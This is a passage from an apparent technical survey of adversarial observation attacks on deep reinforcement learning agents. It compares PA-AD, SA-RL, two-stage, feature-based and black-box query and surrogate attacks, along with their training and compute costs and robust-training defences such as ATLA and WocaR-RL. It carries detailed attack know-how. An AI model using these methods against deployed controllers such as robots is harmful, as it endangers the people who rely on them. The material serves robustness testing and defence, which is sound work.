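| Walker2d | 1,086 | 804 | 880 | −30 |
| HalfCheetah | −660 | −356 | −658 | −315 |
| Ant | −872 | −2,580 | −493 | −841 |

Both hybrids beat SA-RL on three tasks but lost to it on HalfCheetah by more than five standard errors, so chance variation between episodes cannot explain the losses. PA-AD shrinks the learning problem least when the observation is not much larger than the action. This does not by itself explain its loss on HalfCheetah, because HalfCheetah and Walker2d both have 17 measurements and 6 joint forces, and PA-AD won on Walker2d. In Sun and colleagues' test, SA-RL also had two to four times as many attempts as PA-AD, which may account for part of the gap.

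The two hybrids differ clearly only on Ant, where PA-AD left the victim with a return about 1,700 lower than the other hybrid did. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, their results are within two standard errors of each other. The Walker2d results are not comparable, because Qiaoben and colleagues set ε to 0.15 and Sun and colleagues set it to 0.05. The selection of results also favours PA-AD, because Sun and colleagues report their strongest director, while Qiaoben and colleagues trained five deceptive policies and used the one with the median reward.

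The Pong scores of −21 are not a basis for ranking the two attacks either. If Qiaoben and colleagues' limit of 0.004 includes the same factor √d as their PGD step, it allows a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of up to 0.67, 20 times what Sun and colleagues' limit of 0.0002 allows.

PA-AD was also easier to tune than SA-RL. In a test of 216 combinations of settings on Walker2d, about a fifth of the PA-AD runs brought the victim's return below 2,000, compared with one SA-RL run. But the paper does not make clear which objective the actor used in MuJoCo. Sun and colleagues describe the continuous-action version, which has no λ, yet their test of different λ values gives exactly the same Ant and Walker2d returns for λ = 1.

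These victims had no robust training. In Andam and colleagues' later comparison, PA-AD was the strongest attack against only three of the 24 robustly trained agents.

### Targets beyond the perturbation limit

The attacker trains the deceptive policy without the victim or a value of ε, so it can reuse the policy against every agent that plays the same game, at any perturbation limit. But this training does not prevent the policy from relying on actions that no permitted perturbation can make the victim take.

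A small game shows how this can go wrong. In the first state, the victim can go left or right. On the left it normally earns 5, but one action there loses it 100. On the right it normally earns 2, but one action there loses it 10. Suppose a perturbation within the limit can change which way the victim goes and make it take the losing action on the right, but cannot make it take the losing action on the left.

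The deceptive policy goes left and loses 100. An attacked victim that imitates it also goes left, but does not take the action that loses 100 and earns 5, the same as without an attack. A PA-AD director that explores both sides finds that naming that action on the left has no effect, so it learns to send the victim right, where the return is −10.

Imperfect imitation causes two further problems. Once the victim leaves the deceptive policy's route, it can enter states that the deceptive policy rarely visited in training, where that policy's choices may be arbitrary. The divergence D also ignores rewards. Suppose three actions earn 10, 5 and 0, the victim's probabilities for them are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and the deceptive policy almost always takes the third. An attack that can move only 0.1 of probability to the third action reduces D equally whether it takes it from the first or the second,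 but it lowers the expected reward by 1 in the first case and only 0.5 in the second. Sun and colleagues use a similar example to prove that an attack aimed at a worst policy's action need not be optimal.

The size of the problem depends on how many target actions a perturbation within ε can induce. With 100 steps of PGD at ε = 0.005, Sun and colleagues could make a Pong DQN agent take a randomly chosen wrong action every time. The same procedure succeeded only 15% of the time on an image classifier with a similar network. At such a generous limit, it matters little that the deceptive policy doesn't take ε into account, which is consistent with the near-minimum returns that Qiaoben and colleagues measured on Atari DQN agents. The problem should be larger at tighter limits and for agents trained to keep their actions stable under perturbation.

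Unreachable targets may have contributed to the two-stage attack's loss on HalfCheetah, but PA-AD, which trains with its actor in the loop, lost there by a similar margin. If the victim always takes its top-ranked action, the deceptive policy and the PA-AD director have the same input and output, so a tester could also combine the two methods by starting the director's training from the deceptive policy. Neither paper includes this experiment.

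### Reducing the image to a few features

The learned decision can be a change in features rather than an action. Russo and Proutiere had their Pong adversary choose among eight changes, each moving a paddle or the ball by one pixel. The features are the positions of these objects, which they obtain by detecting outlines with a high-pass filter and taking the centre of each object.

This method needs no gradients from the victim, so it works with black-box access, unlike PA-AD and the two-stage attack. It also changes pixels by whole brightness levels, so the perturbation survives saving the image in an ordinary file. Russo and Proutiere put the perturbation's size at ε = 0.013.

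Each image must correspond to exactly one set of features, and vice versa, so that the code can turn altered features back into an image. The permitted perturbations should also be simple to describe in terms of the features, for example as "at most one pixel".

The reduction also excludes every perturbation other than moving an object. A victim that withstands moved paddles and balls may still fail under a fine pixel pattern, so a tester cannot treat the result as the worst case for a given limit on pixel changes.

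Russo and Proutiere also came close to PA-AD's central idea with a critic that rates the victim's actions instead of the perturbations. Training this critic requires observing those actions but not knowing the victim's parameters. Their adversary still has to produce the image itself, whereas in PA-AD the actor does this.

### When the victim has many actions

PA-AD saves effort because most victims have far more inputs than actions. This advantage shrinks as the number of actions grows, and can become a disadvantage. For example, to attack a recommendation system that picks one of 10,000 films from a profile of 50 numbers, SA-RL would have to output 50 numbers. If the system samples films from its probabilities, a PA-AD director would have to output 9,999. If the system always picks its top-ranked film, the director would have to choose among 10,000 targets and learn which of them do harm.

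The exact version of the actor also fails. Fifty inputs can vary the 10,000 probabilities in at most 50 independent ways, so no perturbation can follow most of the directions the director might propose. For those directions, the only permitted solution is to leave the observation unchanged. The relaxed version would still perturb the observation, but the resulting change in the probabilities might bear little relation to the direction the director chose. In Pong, by contrast, there are 28,224 inputs and the probabilities can change in only 5 independent ways.

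Sun and colleagues therefore recommend SA-RL when the action space is much larger than the state space, and expect PA-AD to need slightly more computation than SA-RL when the two spaces are of similar size. They report that PA-AD still did better in CartPole, which they describe as having fewer observation dimensions than actions, but CartPole has four measurements and two actions, as they list in their appendix. PA-AD also beat SA-RL against their MountainCar victim, which does have more actions (three) than measurements (two), but that difference is too small to test the recommendation.

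With continuous actions, the victim may draw its action from a distribution around a mean, so steering only the mean leaves the spread uncontrolled. Sun and colleagues describe a variant in which the actor matches a whole normal distribution centred on the target. *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) supports attacking the whole distribution. Its attack uses PGD to increase the Bhattacharyya distance between the victim's distribution and the original, which grows as the two overlap less. In three robot navigation tasks, it reduced the reward by 22% more on average than the best alternative. The attack has no trained part and so cannot plan, but a hybrid attack could use the same kind of distance to steer the victim towards a target.

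### Later variants

Several later attacks still learn a target and compute the perturbation, but change how one of these is done. *RAT* (2024) replaces the deceptive policy with an "intention policy" trained from human preferences, so the attacker can steer the victim towards a particular behaviour without having a policy that already shows it. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack that separates the choice of when to intervene from the choice of how, and takes its perturbations from a database built in advance, which should reduce the number of gradient passes during the episode.

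In *CIVA*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attack DreamerV3, a world-model agent whose input images each contain 12,288 numbers. They first run PGD on a series of frames from an unattacked episode, looking in each case for the perturbation that makes the victim's critic predict the lowest return. They stack these perturbations in a matrix and use singular value decomposition to extract the 32 patterns that best describe them. During the attack, PGD adjusts only the strengths of the 32 patterns, and a moving average keeps them from changing abruptly between frames.

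CIVA cut the return on a simulated walking task by 26%, under a large perturbation limit of 24/255. It did more damage than PA-AD, and also more than MAD, which cut the return by only 2%. But a single fixed perturbation, computed in advance and added to every frame, cut the return by 23%. Most of the gain over MAD may therefore come from perturbations that persist over time, which an agent with memory cannot average away.

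CIVA minimises the critic's rating of the false image at each step, much like value suppression in the ARB4WM benchmark, rather than learning to plan. The 32 patterns don't reduce the computation in a gradient pass, because the backward pass still runs through the victim to all the pixels. The comparison with PA-AD also has a possible weakness. Wang and colleagues allow preparation only on episodes without an attack. If they held PA-AD to that rule, its director could not learn from the effects of its own perturbations, which it must do to plan.

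### The problem of labels

PA-AD and the two-stage attack both train a policy with reinforcement learning and compute perturbations from gradients, but papers classify them differently. Qiaoben and colleagues call the two-stage attack optimisation-based. Sun and colleagues and *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* group PA-AD with SA-RL as methods that train a reinforcement learning attacker. *SAJA* (2025), a paper on attacking teams of agents, lists PA-AD as a defence because PA-AD uses its director's attacks to train more robust agents.

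The labels matter when a paper claims that one family beats the other. Qiaoben and colleagues report that their optimisation-based attack outperforms the learning-based SA-RL in most MuJoCo tasks. Their attack learns a target and computes the perturbation, so the result is evidence for that combination but does not show that optimisation without training would have won. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, SA-RL beat every per-step attack in the same test. Readers can avoid this confusion by checking what an attack trains, whether the victim and ε are part of that training, and how the attack produces each perturbation.

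| Attack | What the attacker trains | Victim in training | ε in training | How it produces each perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinBest, MAD | Nothing | – | – | Gradients |
| Robust Sarsa | A value estimate | Yes | No | Gradients |
| Two-stage | A policy that chooses actions | No | No | Gradients |
| PA-AD | A policy that chooses actions or directions | Yes | Yes | Gradients |
| Feature-based | A policy that chooses a feature change | Yes | Yes | Redrawing the image |
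| SA-RL | A policy that outputs the perturbation | Yes | Yes | One pass through the adversary |

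## The adversary's training budget against the victim's

Every attack in that table except MinBest and MAD needs training before it can perturb an observation. The simplest way to judge how much training is to compare the environment steps that one adversary needs with those the victim needed. Sun and colleagues gave SA-RL and PA-AD equal budgets in each test, so their rows apply to both methods. Their MuJoCo victims came from Zhang and colleagues, whose 2021 paper gives the budgets. The rows for Qiaoben and colleagues cover the training of one deceptive policy for their two-stage attack.

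| Source | Victim | Victim's training | One adversary's training | Adversary's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Atari, DQN | 6 million frames | 5 million frames | 83% |
| Sun and colleagues | Atari, A2C | 10 million frames | 10 million frames | 100% |
| Sun and colleagues | Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, PPO | 2 million steps | 2 million steps | 100% |
| Sun and colleagues | Ant, PPO | 10 million steps | 5 million steps | 50% |
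| Qiaoben and colleagues | Atari, DQN or PPO | 10 million steps | 1 million steps | 10% |
| Qiaoben and colleagues | Atari, A2C | 40 million steps | 1 million steps | 2.5% |

A single SA-RL or PA-AD adversary therefore trained for 50% to 100% as many steps as its victim. This share does not show whether the budget was large enough. On Atari, SA-RL trained for as long as the A2C victims had and still did no more damage than noise. In the earlier extrapolation from Ant, the requirement for one Atari frame was 320 million steps, 53 times as many as the DQN victims trained for in total.

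The deceptive policy needs much less training, partly because losing can be easy. A Pong player that never moves its paddle already loses most points, while a good player must learn to track the ball. The share is also low because the victim trained for a long time. Sun and colleagues trained their A2C victims for 10 million frames, and the same million steps would be 10% of that instead of 2.5%.

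The gap widens when the deceptive policy is reused. It depends on neither the victim nor ε, so one policy is enough to test three DQN agents for the same game at four values of ε. PA-AD would need 12 adversaries for the same tests, or 60 million frames at Sun and colleagues' budget.

### Frames, steps and updates

Sun and colleagues count Atari training in frames without saying whether they include the frames that the agent skips. If they counted the same way for victim and adversary, the shares in the table are right either way, but comparisons between papers are less reliable. For example, Qiaoben and colleagues trained their A2C victims for 40 million steps. That is four times Sun and colleagues' 10 million frames if each decision covers one frame, but 16 times if each decision covers four.

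Qiaoben and colleagues say they trained each deceptive policy in MuJoCo for 1,000 steps, which they describe as far fewer than the victim needed, but it is unclear what they count as a step. If they mean environment steps, 1,000 is one full HalfCheetah episode, and PPO could hardly learn from a single episode how to earn the lowest possible return. They may mean policy updates. PPO programs commonly collect 2,048 environment steps for each update, so 1,000 updates would take about 2 million environment steps, as many as the victim's own training on three of the four tasks. On those tasks, the deceptive policy's training could be 0.05% or about 100% as long as the victim's, so the figure is not evidence that the attack needs little training in MuJoCo.

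Step counts can also be a poor guide to training time. Qiaoben and colleagues needed up to three days to train a DQN victim for 10 million steps, but at most one day to train an A2C victim for 40 million. They used A2C to train the deceptive policies that they aimed at DQN victims. At those rates, a deceptive policy's million steps would take about 36 minutes, which is less than 1% of the DQN victim's training time, although it is 10% of the victim's steps. The time comparison is rough because both training times are upper limits.

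### Fifty adversaries for one result

Published attack results usually come from many training runs. For MuJoCo, Sun and colleagues report the strongest of 50 PA-AD adversaries. If each adversary trained for its full budget, one Hopper result took 100 million steps (2 million per adversary), or 50 times the victim's training, and one Ant result took 250 million (5 million per adversary), or 25 times the victim's training. Zhang and colleagues trained 100 to 200 SA-RL adversaries per agent, which would total 200 to 400 million steps at 2 million each.

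Qiaoben and colleagues used the median of their five deceptive policies to reduce the effect of chance, not to find the strongest attack, so a tester could reasonably train just one.

Zhang and colleagues used the victim's settings to narrow their search for good adversary settings. For agents trained without an adversary, they varied the learning rates of the adversary's policy and value networks between 0.3 and 3 times the victim's. They tried constant and falling learning rates, and entropy coefficients of 0 and 0.003. The entropy coefficient sets how strongly training rewards the adversary for keeping its perturbations varied. Unlike a developer, an outside tester with black-box access may not have all of the victim's settings, and would then have to search more widely.

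The test of 216 settings on Walker2d gives an idea of what an uninformed search costs. One SA-RL setting and roughly 43 PA-AD settings brought the victim's return below 2,000. Suppose a tester tries settings in random order until one succeeds. With k good settings among n, this takes (n + 1)/(k + 1) runs on average:

- SA-RL needs 217/2, or about 109 runs, which take 217 million steps.
- PA-AD needs 217/44, or about 5 runs, which take 10 million steps.

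The tester does not know how low the return can go and so cannot tell when to stop. If the tester tries ten random settings, the chance that at least one is good is about 5% for SA-RL and 90% for PA-AD. These figures depend on which settings Sun and colleagues put in their grid, and the one successful SA-RL run may have been partly luck. Even so, a difference this large matters more to a tester than the number of steps in a single run.

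### Training time in hours

Sun and colleagues also measured average training times on GeForce RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards.

| Task | Numbers in one observation | Steps | SA-RL, hours | PA-AD, hours | Time saved by PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 17 | 2 million | 1.92 | 1.46 | 24% |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 2 million | 1.76 | 1.40 | 20% |
| Ant | 111 | 5 million | 4.88 | 3.76 | 23% |

The PA-AD paper concludes that its method saves time over SA-RL especially where observations are large, as on Ant. But the percentage saved was no higher on Ant than on Walker2d. Training on Ant took longer because both methods ran for 2.5 times as many steps. Per million steps, SA-RL needed 0.96 hours on Walker2d and 0.98 on Ant, even though Ant's observation has more than six times as many numbers.

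Sun and colleagues attribute the saving to PA-AD's smaller output, which needs a smaller network, but this does not fit the figures well. In a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, the smaller output removes 11% of the weights on Walker2d and 36% on Ant, yet the time saved was nearly the same on both. PA-AD also has to compute a gradient through the victim at every step, which SA-RL does not. The saving may instead come from how they implemented the two methods.

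A larger observation therefore hardly slows down each step in MuJoCo, and it lengthens training only if the adversary needs more steps to learn. On Atari, it could both slow down each step and increase the number of steps needed, because the adversary's output layer is so much larger.

The time per run matters little in the tuning example. PA-AD saves only about half an hour per run on Walker2d, but in the search that stops at the first success, it takes about 7 hours in total, compared with 208 for SA-RL, if the runs follow one another on one card.

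### When a trained adversary pays for itself

A learned adversary is trained once, whereas PGD solves a new problem at every step of every test. Over enough tests, the trained adversary could need less computation in total. We can find the break-even point by counting a forward pass through a network as 1 unit and a backward pass as 2, the usual ratio according to Schott and colleagues.

Each PGD iteration needs one pass of each kind, so ten-step PGD costs 30 units per attacked step. A finished adversary costs 1 unit, for a single forward pass. Each step of its training costs 5:

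1. The adversary's forward pass, which produces the perturbation, costs 1 unit.
2. The victim's forward pass, which produces the action, costs 1 unit.
3. The update, with a forward and a backward pass through the adversary, costs 3 units.

Training for 5 million steps therefore costs 25 million units. After N attacked steps, the two totals are equal when

30N = 25,000,000 + N

which gives N = 25,000,000/29, or about 862,000 attacked steps. This is 862 episodes of 1,000 steps, or 17 tests of 50 episodes. All of these tests must use the same victim and the same perturbation limit, and the two attacks must be equally strong.

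The result is sensitive to the assumptions. The table changes one at a time.

| Change to the example | Break-even point in attacked steps |
|---|---|
| None | 862,000 |
| PPO reuses each batch for ten rounds of updates | 5.5 million |
| Each simulator step takes as long as 30 units | 6.0 million |
| The alternative is one-step FGSM | 12.5 million |
| The tester trains 50 adversaries and keeps the strongest | 43 million |

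The simulator adds to the computation needed for training but not to the difference between the attacks during testing, because the test episodes run with either attack. With 50 adversaries, the tester would need to run 862 tests of 50 episodes each before the computation saved in testing matched the computation used for training. Few testers attack one unchanged agent that often, so saving computation is seldom a good reason to train an adversary.

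The example leaves out the adversary's critic, which adds computation to training, and assumes that the adversary's network is as large as the victim's. It also doesn't account for parallel processing on a GPU. A training update can process thousands of stored steps at once, but the ten iterations of PGD must run in sequence. The same amount of computation may therefore take less time in training than in PGD, which would lower the break-even point.

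The least realistic assumption is that the attacks are equally strong. Running MAD for any number of extra episodes would not have made it as strong as SA-RL on HalfCheetah, and on Atari an adversary that does no better than noise never justifies the compute used to train it.

### The survey's cost table

Schott and colleagues compare many more attacks in their survey, and the table gives a selection. They describe the computation each attack needs, both before and during the test, by the number of steps and the forward and backward passes per step. T is the number of attacked steps. One plus sign means several iterations, two mean a slower search or some interaction with the environment, and three mean the full training of an extra model.

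| Attack | Before the test | During the test |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | (0, 0, 0) | (T, 1, 1) |
| PGD | (0, 0, 0) | (T, +, +) |
| Search without gradients | (0, 0, 0) | (T, ++, 0) |
| One fixed perturbation for all observations | (++, 1, 1) | (T, 0, 0) |
| SA-RL | (+++, 1, 1) | (T, 1, 0) |
| Perturbation network trained through the victim's gradients | (+++, 2, 2) | (T, 1, 0) |
| PA-AD | (+++, 2, 2) | (T, 2, 1) |

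The survey lists SA-RL under the name ATLA, which is the robust training method that uses SA-RL. It also lists MAD as a one-step attack, although Sun and colleagues ran it with ten iterations.

To reduce each row to one number, Schott and colleagues multiply the passes by their unit costs and add the two phases. With a backward pass at twice the cost of a forward pass, the total is

S = T_test (F + 2B) + T_train (F′ + 2B′)

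where F and B are the forward and backward passes per attacked step, and F′ and B′ are those per training step.

The survey counts only one forward pass and one backward pass, which gives SA-RL 3 units per training step instead of the 5 in the worked example. The break-even point against ten-step PGD falls to 15,000,000/29, or about 517,000 attacked steps.

PA-AD uses 6 units of compute per training step and 4 per attacked step, while ten-step PGD needs no training and uses 30 per attacked step. If PA-AD trains for 5 million steps, its total compute matches PGD's after 30,000,000/26, or about 1.15 million, attacked steps. PA-AD always uses more compute than FGSM, which needs no training and uses only 3 units per attacked step. The only reason to prefer PA-AD to FGSM is therefore that it does more damage, as it did in all 13 of Sun and colleagues' Atari tests.

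In the formula, Schott and colleagues define a training step as either an environment interaction or a policy update. One PPO update can use thousands of interactions, so two attacks with the same T_train may differ by a factor of thousands in the number of interactions they need. The MuJoCo figure of 1,000 steps for the deceptive policies could likewise mean interactions or updates. The survey also counts only one training run per attack, which leaves out the runs needed for tuning.

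### Adversaries that play as opponents

Some of the best-known figures for adversaries that need little training come from a different kind of attack, in which the adversary is the victim's opponent in a two-player game. The adversary changes what the victim sees by making ordinary moves, without altering the victim's input directly.

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) trained opponents for simulated humanoid robots in contests such as sumo wrestling. The opponents trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victims' training. The share is small because the victims had trained for at least 680 million steps. The opponents still trained for four times as many steps as Sun and colleagues used for an SA-RL adversary for Ant.

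In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Training their adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and the adversary won more than 97% of games against a superhuman version of the program. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences, including repeated training against new adversaries. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat every defended version.

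These results show that finding a weakness can take much less training than acquiring the skill, but they are a poor guide to how much training it takes to perturb images. A Go adversary chooses one of at most 362 moves, and a humanoid opponent sets a modest number of joint forces. An SA-RL adversary on Atari has to set 28,224 numbers. PA-AD's director is closer to an opponent, since it picks from a short list when the victim is a DQN agent.

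The defender's problem also differs. Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent facing a fixed opponent still solves an ordinary Markov decision process. If a fixed adversary instead alters the agent's observations, the problem becomes partially observable and harder, as in the earlier gridworld.

### Keeping the adversary up to date during robust training

Developers who train an agent to withstand attacks need even more computation, because the agent changes with every update and an adversary trained against an earlier version can become obsolete. Training a new adversary from scratch after each update would be impractical. At 2,048 steps per update, an agent that trains for 2 million steps goes through about 977 updates, and training each new adversary for 2 million steps would take almost 2 billion steps in total.

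The alternative that takes the least computation is to train one adversary and keep it fixed. Schott and colleagues warn that the agent may then learn to resist only that adversary's perturbations, and that its new behaviour may take it into states the adversary never encountered in training.

Zhang and colleagues' method, ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries), keeps both networks and updates them in turn:

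1. The agent plays a batch of steps under attack, and PPO updates the agent while the adversary stays fixed.
2. The two play a new batch, and PPO updates the adversary while the agent stays fixed.
3. The loop returns to the first stage.

Zhang and colleagues gave each network one update per round and did not tune this ratio. Schott and colleagues say the adversary usually gets more updates than the agent. With batches of equal size and k adversary updates for each agent update, training needs 1 + k times as many environment steps as the agent's updates alone. Using the same batch for both networks avoids the extra steps, but Schott and colleagues warn that this can make training less stable.

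ATLA also needs more agent training. Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary PPO agents for 2 million steps on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and ATLA agents for 5 million. On Ant they trained both for 10 million. They do not say whether the ATLA figures include the adversary's batches. If not, ATLA used twice as many environment steps as reported. They also trained 21 agents for each combination of task and method and reported the one with median robustness, so a single ATLA result on Hopper took at least 105 million steps.

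### Robustness that arrives late

Zhang and colleagues tested ATLA agents at five points during training. These agents had an LSTM and the same kind of penalty as SA-PPO. The table gives average returns over 50 episodes.

| Share of training completed | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, no attack | 3,440 | 1,161 | 3,013 | 3,569 | 3,291 |
| Hopper, Robust Sarsa | 716 | 631 | 1,089 | 3,181 | 2,244 |
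| Walker2d, no attack | 989 | 3,506 | 2,203 | 3,803 | 3,842 |
| Walker2d, Robust Sarsa | 882 | 1,744 | 739 | 2,550 | 3,239 |

After a fifth of its training, the Hopper agent already earned more without an attack than it did at the end, but the Robust Sarsa attack reduced its return to 716. A developer who stopped training when performance without an attack levelled off would have kept a fragile agent. However, longer training does not guarantee a more robust agent, because the Hopper agent's return under attack fell by almost a third over the last fifth of training.

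### A stronger adversary for the same number of steps

Sun and colleagues' PA-ATLA replaces the SA-RL adversary in ATLA with PA-AD. They compared the two methods at ATLA's usual budgets and at reduced budgets of 2 million steps, or 5 million on Ant. The table shows the lowest return under any of the attacks they ran.

| Task | ATLA, full budget | PA-ATLA, full budget | ATLA, reduced | PA-ATLA, reduced |
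|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,232 | 1,529 | 477 | 1,024 |
| Walker2d | 1,224 | 2,248 | 516 | 1,072 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,576 | 3,840 | 856 | 1,670 |
| Ant | 220 | 2,986 | −18 | 2,403 |

At equal budgets, PA-ATLA produced a more robust agent than ATLA on every task. Sun and colleagues present it as the better choice when computing power is limited. But the stronger adversary did not fully make up for the missing training steps, because PA-ATLA on the reduced budget beat ATLA on the full budget only on Ant and did worse on the other three tasks.

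The comparison also favours PA-ATLA because its agents had trained against PA-AD, which was the most damaging attack in 15 of the 16 cases. Under SA-RL, the agents with reduced budgets performed much more similarly, with ATLA slightly better on Hopper and HalfCheetah and PA-ATLA better on Walker2d and Ant.

The fully trained ATLA agent on Ant shows that this kind of specialisation can leave an agent vulnerable to a different learned attack. After ten million steps of training against SA-RL, it kept a return of 3,765 under that attack but only 220 under PA-AD. PA-ATLA agents were less specialised, and on Ant the fully trained one kept 3,694 under SA-RL.

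Training against an adversary helped less when the observations were images. Sun and colleagues used several methods to train A2C agents on BankHeist, then attacked the agents with PA-AD.

| Training method | No attack | PA-AD, ε = 1/255 | PA-AD, ε = 3/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary A2C | 1,228 | 436 | 284 |
| A2C trained against MinBest | 948 | 704 | 521 |
| SA-A2C, which penalises changes of action | 1,029 | 836 | 644 |
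| PA-ATLA | 1,076 | 862 | 757 |

SA-A2C trains no adversary, yet at the smaller limit its return was within 26 points of PA-ATLA's, well within the variation between episodes. PA-ATLA had a clearer lead at the larger limit. Training against MinBest also required no learned adversary, but it produced a weaker agent, both with and without an attack.

### Robust training without an adversary policy

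Several later methods try to prepare the agent for an attacker that plans without training one. WocaR-RL, which Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, trains a second critic to estimate the return under the worst attack. Its estimate Q_w satisfies

Q_w(s, a) = r + γ min over a′ in A(s′) of Q_w(s′, a′)

where A(s′) contains every action that some permitted perturbation of s′ could make the agent take. Bounds on the network's outputs give an approximation of this set. The agent then learns to do well by both critics.

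Because the second critic learns from the agent's own experience, WocaR-RL needs no extra environment steps to train an attacker. It does need extra computation to calculate the bounds and train the critic. If the bounds are loose, A(s′) includes actions that no real attack could cause, and the agent may become too cautious.

*Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary* (Nakanishi, Kubo et al., 2024) replaces the hard perturbation limit with a penalty that grows as the adversary departs from a distribution of likely perturbations, which the developer chooses. For a suitable penalty, a formula gives the best adversary in terms of the critic's estimates, so there is no second policy to train. This suits off-policy agents such as SAC, whose stored experience would otherwise come from training against outdated adversaries. The protection depends on the chosen distribution,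 and an attacker who ignores it may find perturbations the agent is not prepared for.

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, from January 2026, addresses another way to waste a training budget. An attack that is too strong can leave the agent with no reward to learn from, while one that is too weak teaches it little. The method adjusts the attack's strength so that the agent can still obtain a chosen share of the reward. The perturbations follow a critic's gradient, so the developer does not have to retrain an attacking policy, but the critic must still be updated as the agent changes.

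## Testing without gradients or under a time limit

PGD needs gradients through the victim, and SA-RL needs a simulator that can run millions of steps. A tester may have neither, for example when a supplier's robot comes with control software that only returns actions. If the robot cannot pause, the tester also has to compute each perturbation before the next action is due.

SA-RL needs no gradients from the victim, so a tester can use it for black-box testing. The tester can also compute gradients on a substitute network or estimate the victim's gradient from its outputs.

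### Gradients from a substitute network

A perturbation computed for one network often fools another trained on the same task, so a tester can train a surrogate agent, run FGSM on it and pass the altered observation to the victim. Huang and colleagues tested this on their four Atari games with two levels of attacker knowledge. At the first, the attacker knows the victim's training algorithm, settings and architecture, but not its initial random weights. At the second, the attacker does not know the algorithm either, and uses a surrogate trained with a different one.

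The attack became weaker at each level, but in most games even the second kind of surrogate significantly lowered the victim's return, especially at larger ε. Under an ℓ1 limit, attacks using this surrogate did nearly as much damage in most cases as attacks using the victim's own gradients. This may be because ℓ1 attacks can draw things like a fake ball, which would mislead any agent that tracks the ball.

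A surrogate takes about as many steps to train as the victim did, so it needs roughly as much training as one SA-RL adversary. On images, training a surrogate is more likely to succeed than training an adversary, because ordinary agents do learn to play Atari games. The surrogate also doesn't depend on ε, and the tester can reuse it against other agents for the same game.

Huang and colleagues' attacker still needs the simulator to train the surrogate. Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2020), in *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, remove that requirement. Their attacker can alter the victim's observations and eavesdrop on some of the signals between the victim and its environment, then trains one of three substitute networks:

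- An imitator predicts the victim's action from the observation, so the attacker must see the actions.
- An assessor predicts the return from each observation onwards, so the attacker must see the rewards.
- A "psychic" predicts the next frame and needs only the observations.

Against DQN and PPO agents in four Atari games, the imitator did about as much damage as a surrogate trained in the simulator. The assessor generally needed a larger ε. The psychic was also weaker in most games, but it roughly matched the others in Breakout, where the current frame almost completely determines the next one. All the victims had trained with random noise, so a simple weakness to noise does not explain the damage.

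An iterated attack with momentum was no better than a single gradient step in these tests. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that the extra iterations fit the perturbation too closely to the substitute, which makes it less effective against the victim.

The imitator can be trained without a simulator, but it needs a lot of recorded play. Inkawhich and colleagues filled a buffer with 100,000 steps, went through it 30 times in batches of 64, and repeated this until they reached 2.5 million training iterations. If one iteration is one batch, this takes about 53 buffers, or 5.3 million steps. At 15 decisions a second, the victim would have to play for about four days.

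### Estimating the gradient from queries

If the victim returns action probabilities or Q-values, the tester can estimate its gradient by changing one input at a time. Xiao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the finite-difference formula

∂L/∂sᵢ ≈ [ L(s + h eᵢ) − L(s − h eᵢ) ] / 2h

where L is the harm score, h is a small number, and eᵢ is 1 for input i and 0 for every other input. Each input takes two queries, so a single 84-by-84 image takes 14,112. FGSM or PGD can then use the estimate in place of the true gradient.

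Xiao and colleagues reduce the number of queries by assuming that pixels with large gradients lie close together. They start with a random sample of pixels, keep those with large estimated gradients, query their neighbours, and repeat. In TORCS, a driving simulator, ten rounds took about 1,230 queries per image and 100 rounds took about 6,000, and the attacks did similar damage to those using the full estimate. Attacks using the full estimate or an imitator did more damage in TORCS than attacks using a separately trained surrogate.

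Estimating a gradient by finite differences on one Atari frame takes 14,112 forward passes, compared with the equivalent of 3 for FGSM with the victim's parameters. Under the assumptions of the earlier break-even example, training an adversary for 5 million steps takes as much compute as estimating gradients for about 1,800 attacked steps, or two episodes. On Hopper, which has 11 inputs, one estimate takes 22 queries, so the two methods use equal compute at about 1.2 million attacked steps. Finite differences therefore take little compute on small observations, where a trained adversary would also work, but a lot on images, where training tends to fail.

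*Minimalistic Attacks* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2019) avoids estimating gradients by changing only a few pixels. A genetic algorithm starts with ten random choices of pixels and brightness values, keeps the best, and recombines and alters them. It stops when a different action becomes the most likely, or after 400 queries. Changing two pixels reduced a DQN agent's return on Qbert from 10,000 to 0. On Breakout, changing one pixel in an average of six frames per episode reduced another DQN agent's return from 224 to 13.7. The attack can turn a black pixel white, so these results do not show how well it would work under a small ℓ∞ limit.

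Neither method works as described if the victim returns only its chosen action, because most queries would return the same action. Training an imitator avoids this problem because it requires only the victim's actions.

### An attack built from recorded demonstrations

Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, attack agents that must obey a safety rule. The attacker has no access to the victim's parameters, never queries it while preparing the attack or searching for a perturbation, and does not know the rule. The only information about the victim is 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour, which contain 6,000 steps in most of the tasks. The attacker trains three small networks:

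1. A dynamics model f learns from the recordings to predict the next observation from the current observation and action.
2. A surrogate policy π̂ practises the task in a simulator for two rounds of 6,000 steps.
3. A danger score c learns to tell the surrogate's observations from the recorded ones, so it should be high in situations that a safe controller avoids. The surrogate in turn learns to avoid high scores.

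At every control step, 25 iterations of PGD look for the false observation ŝ that maximises

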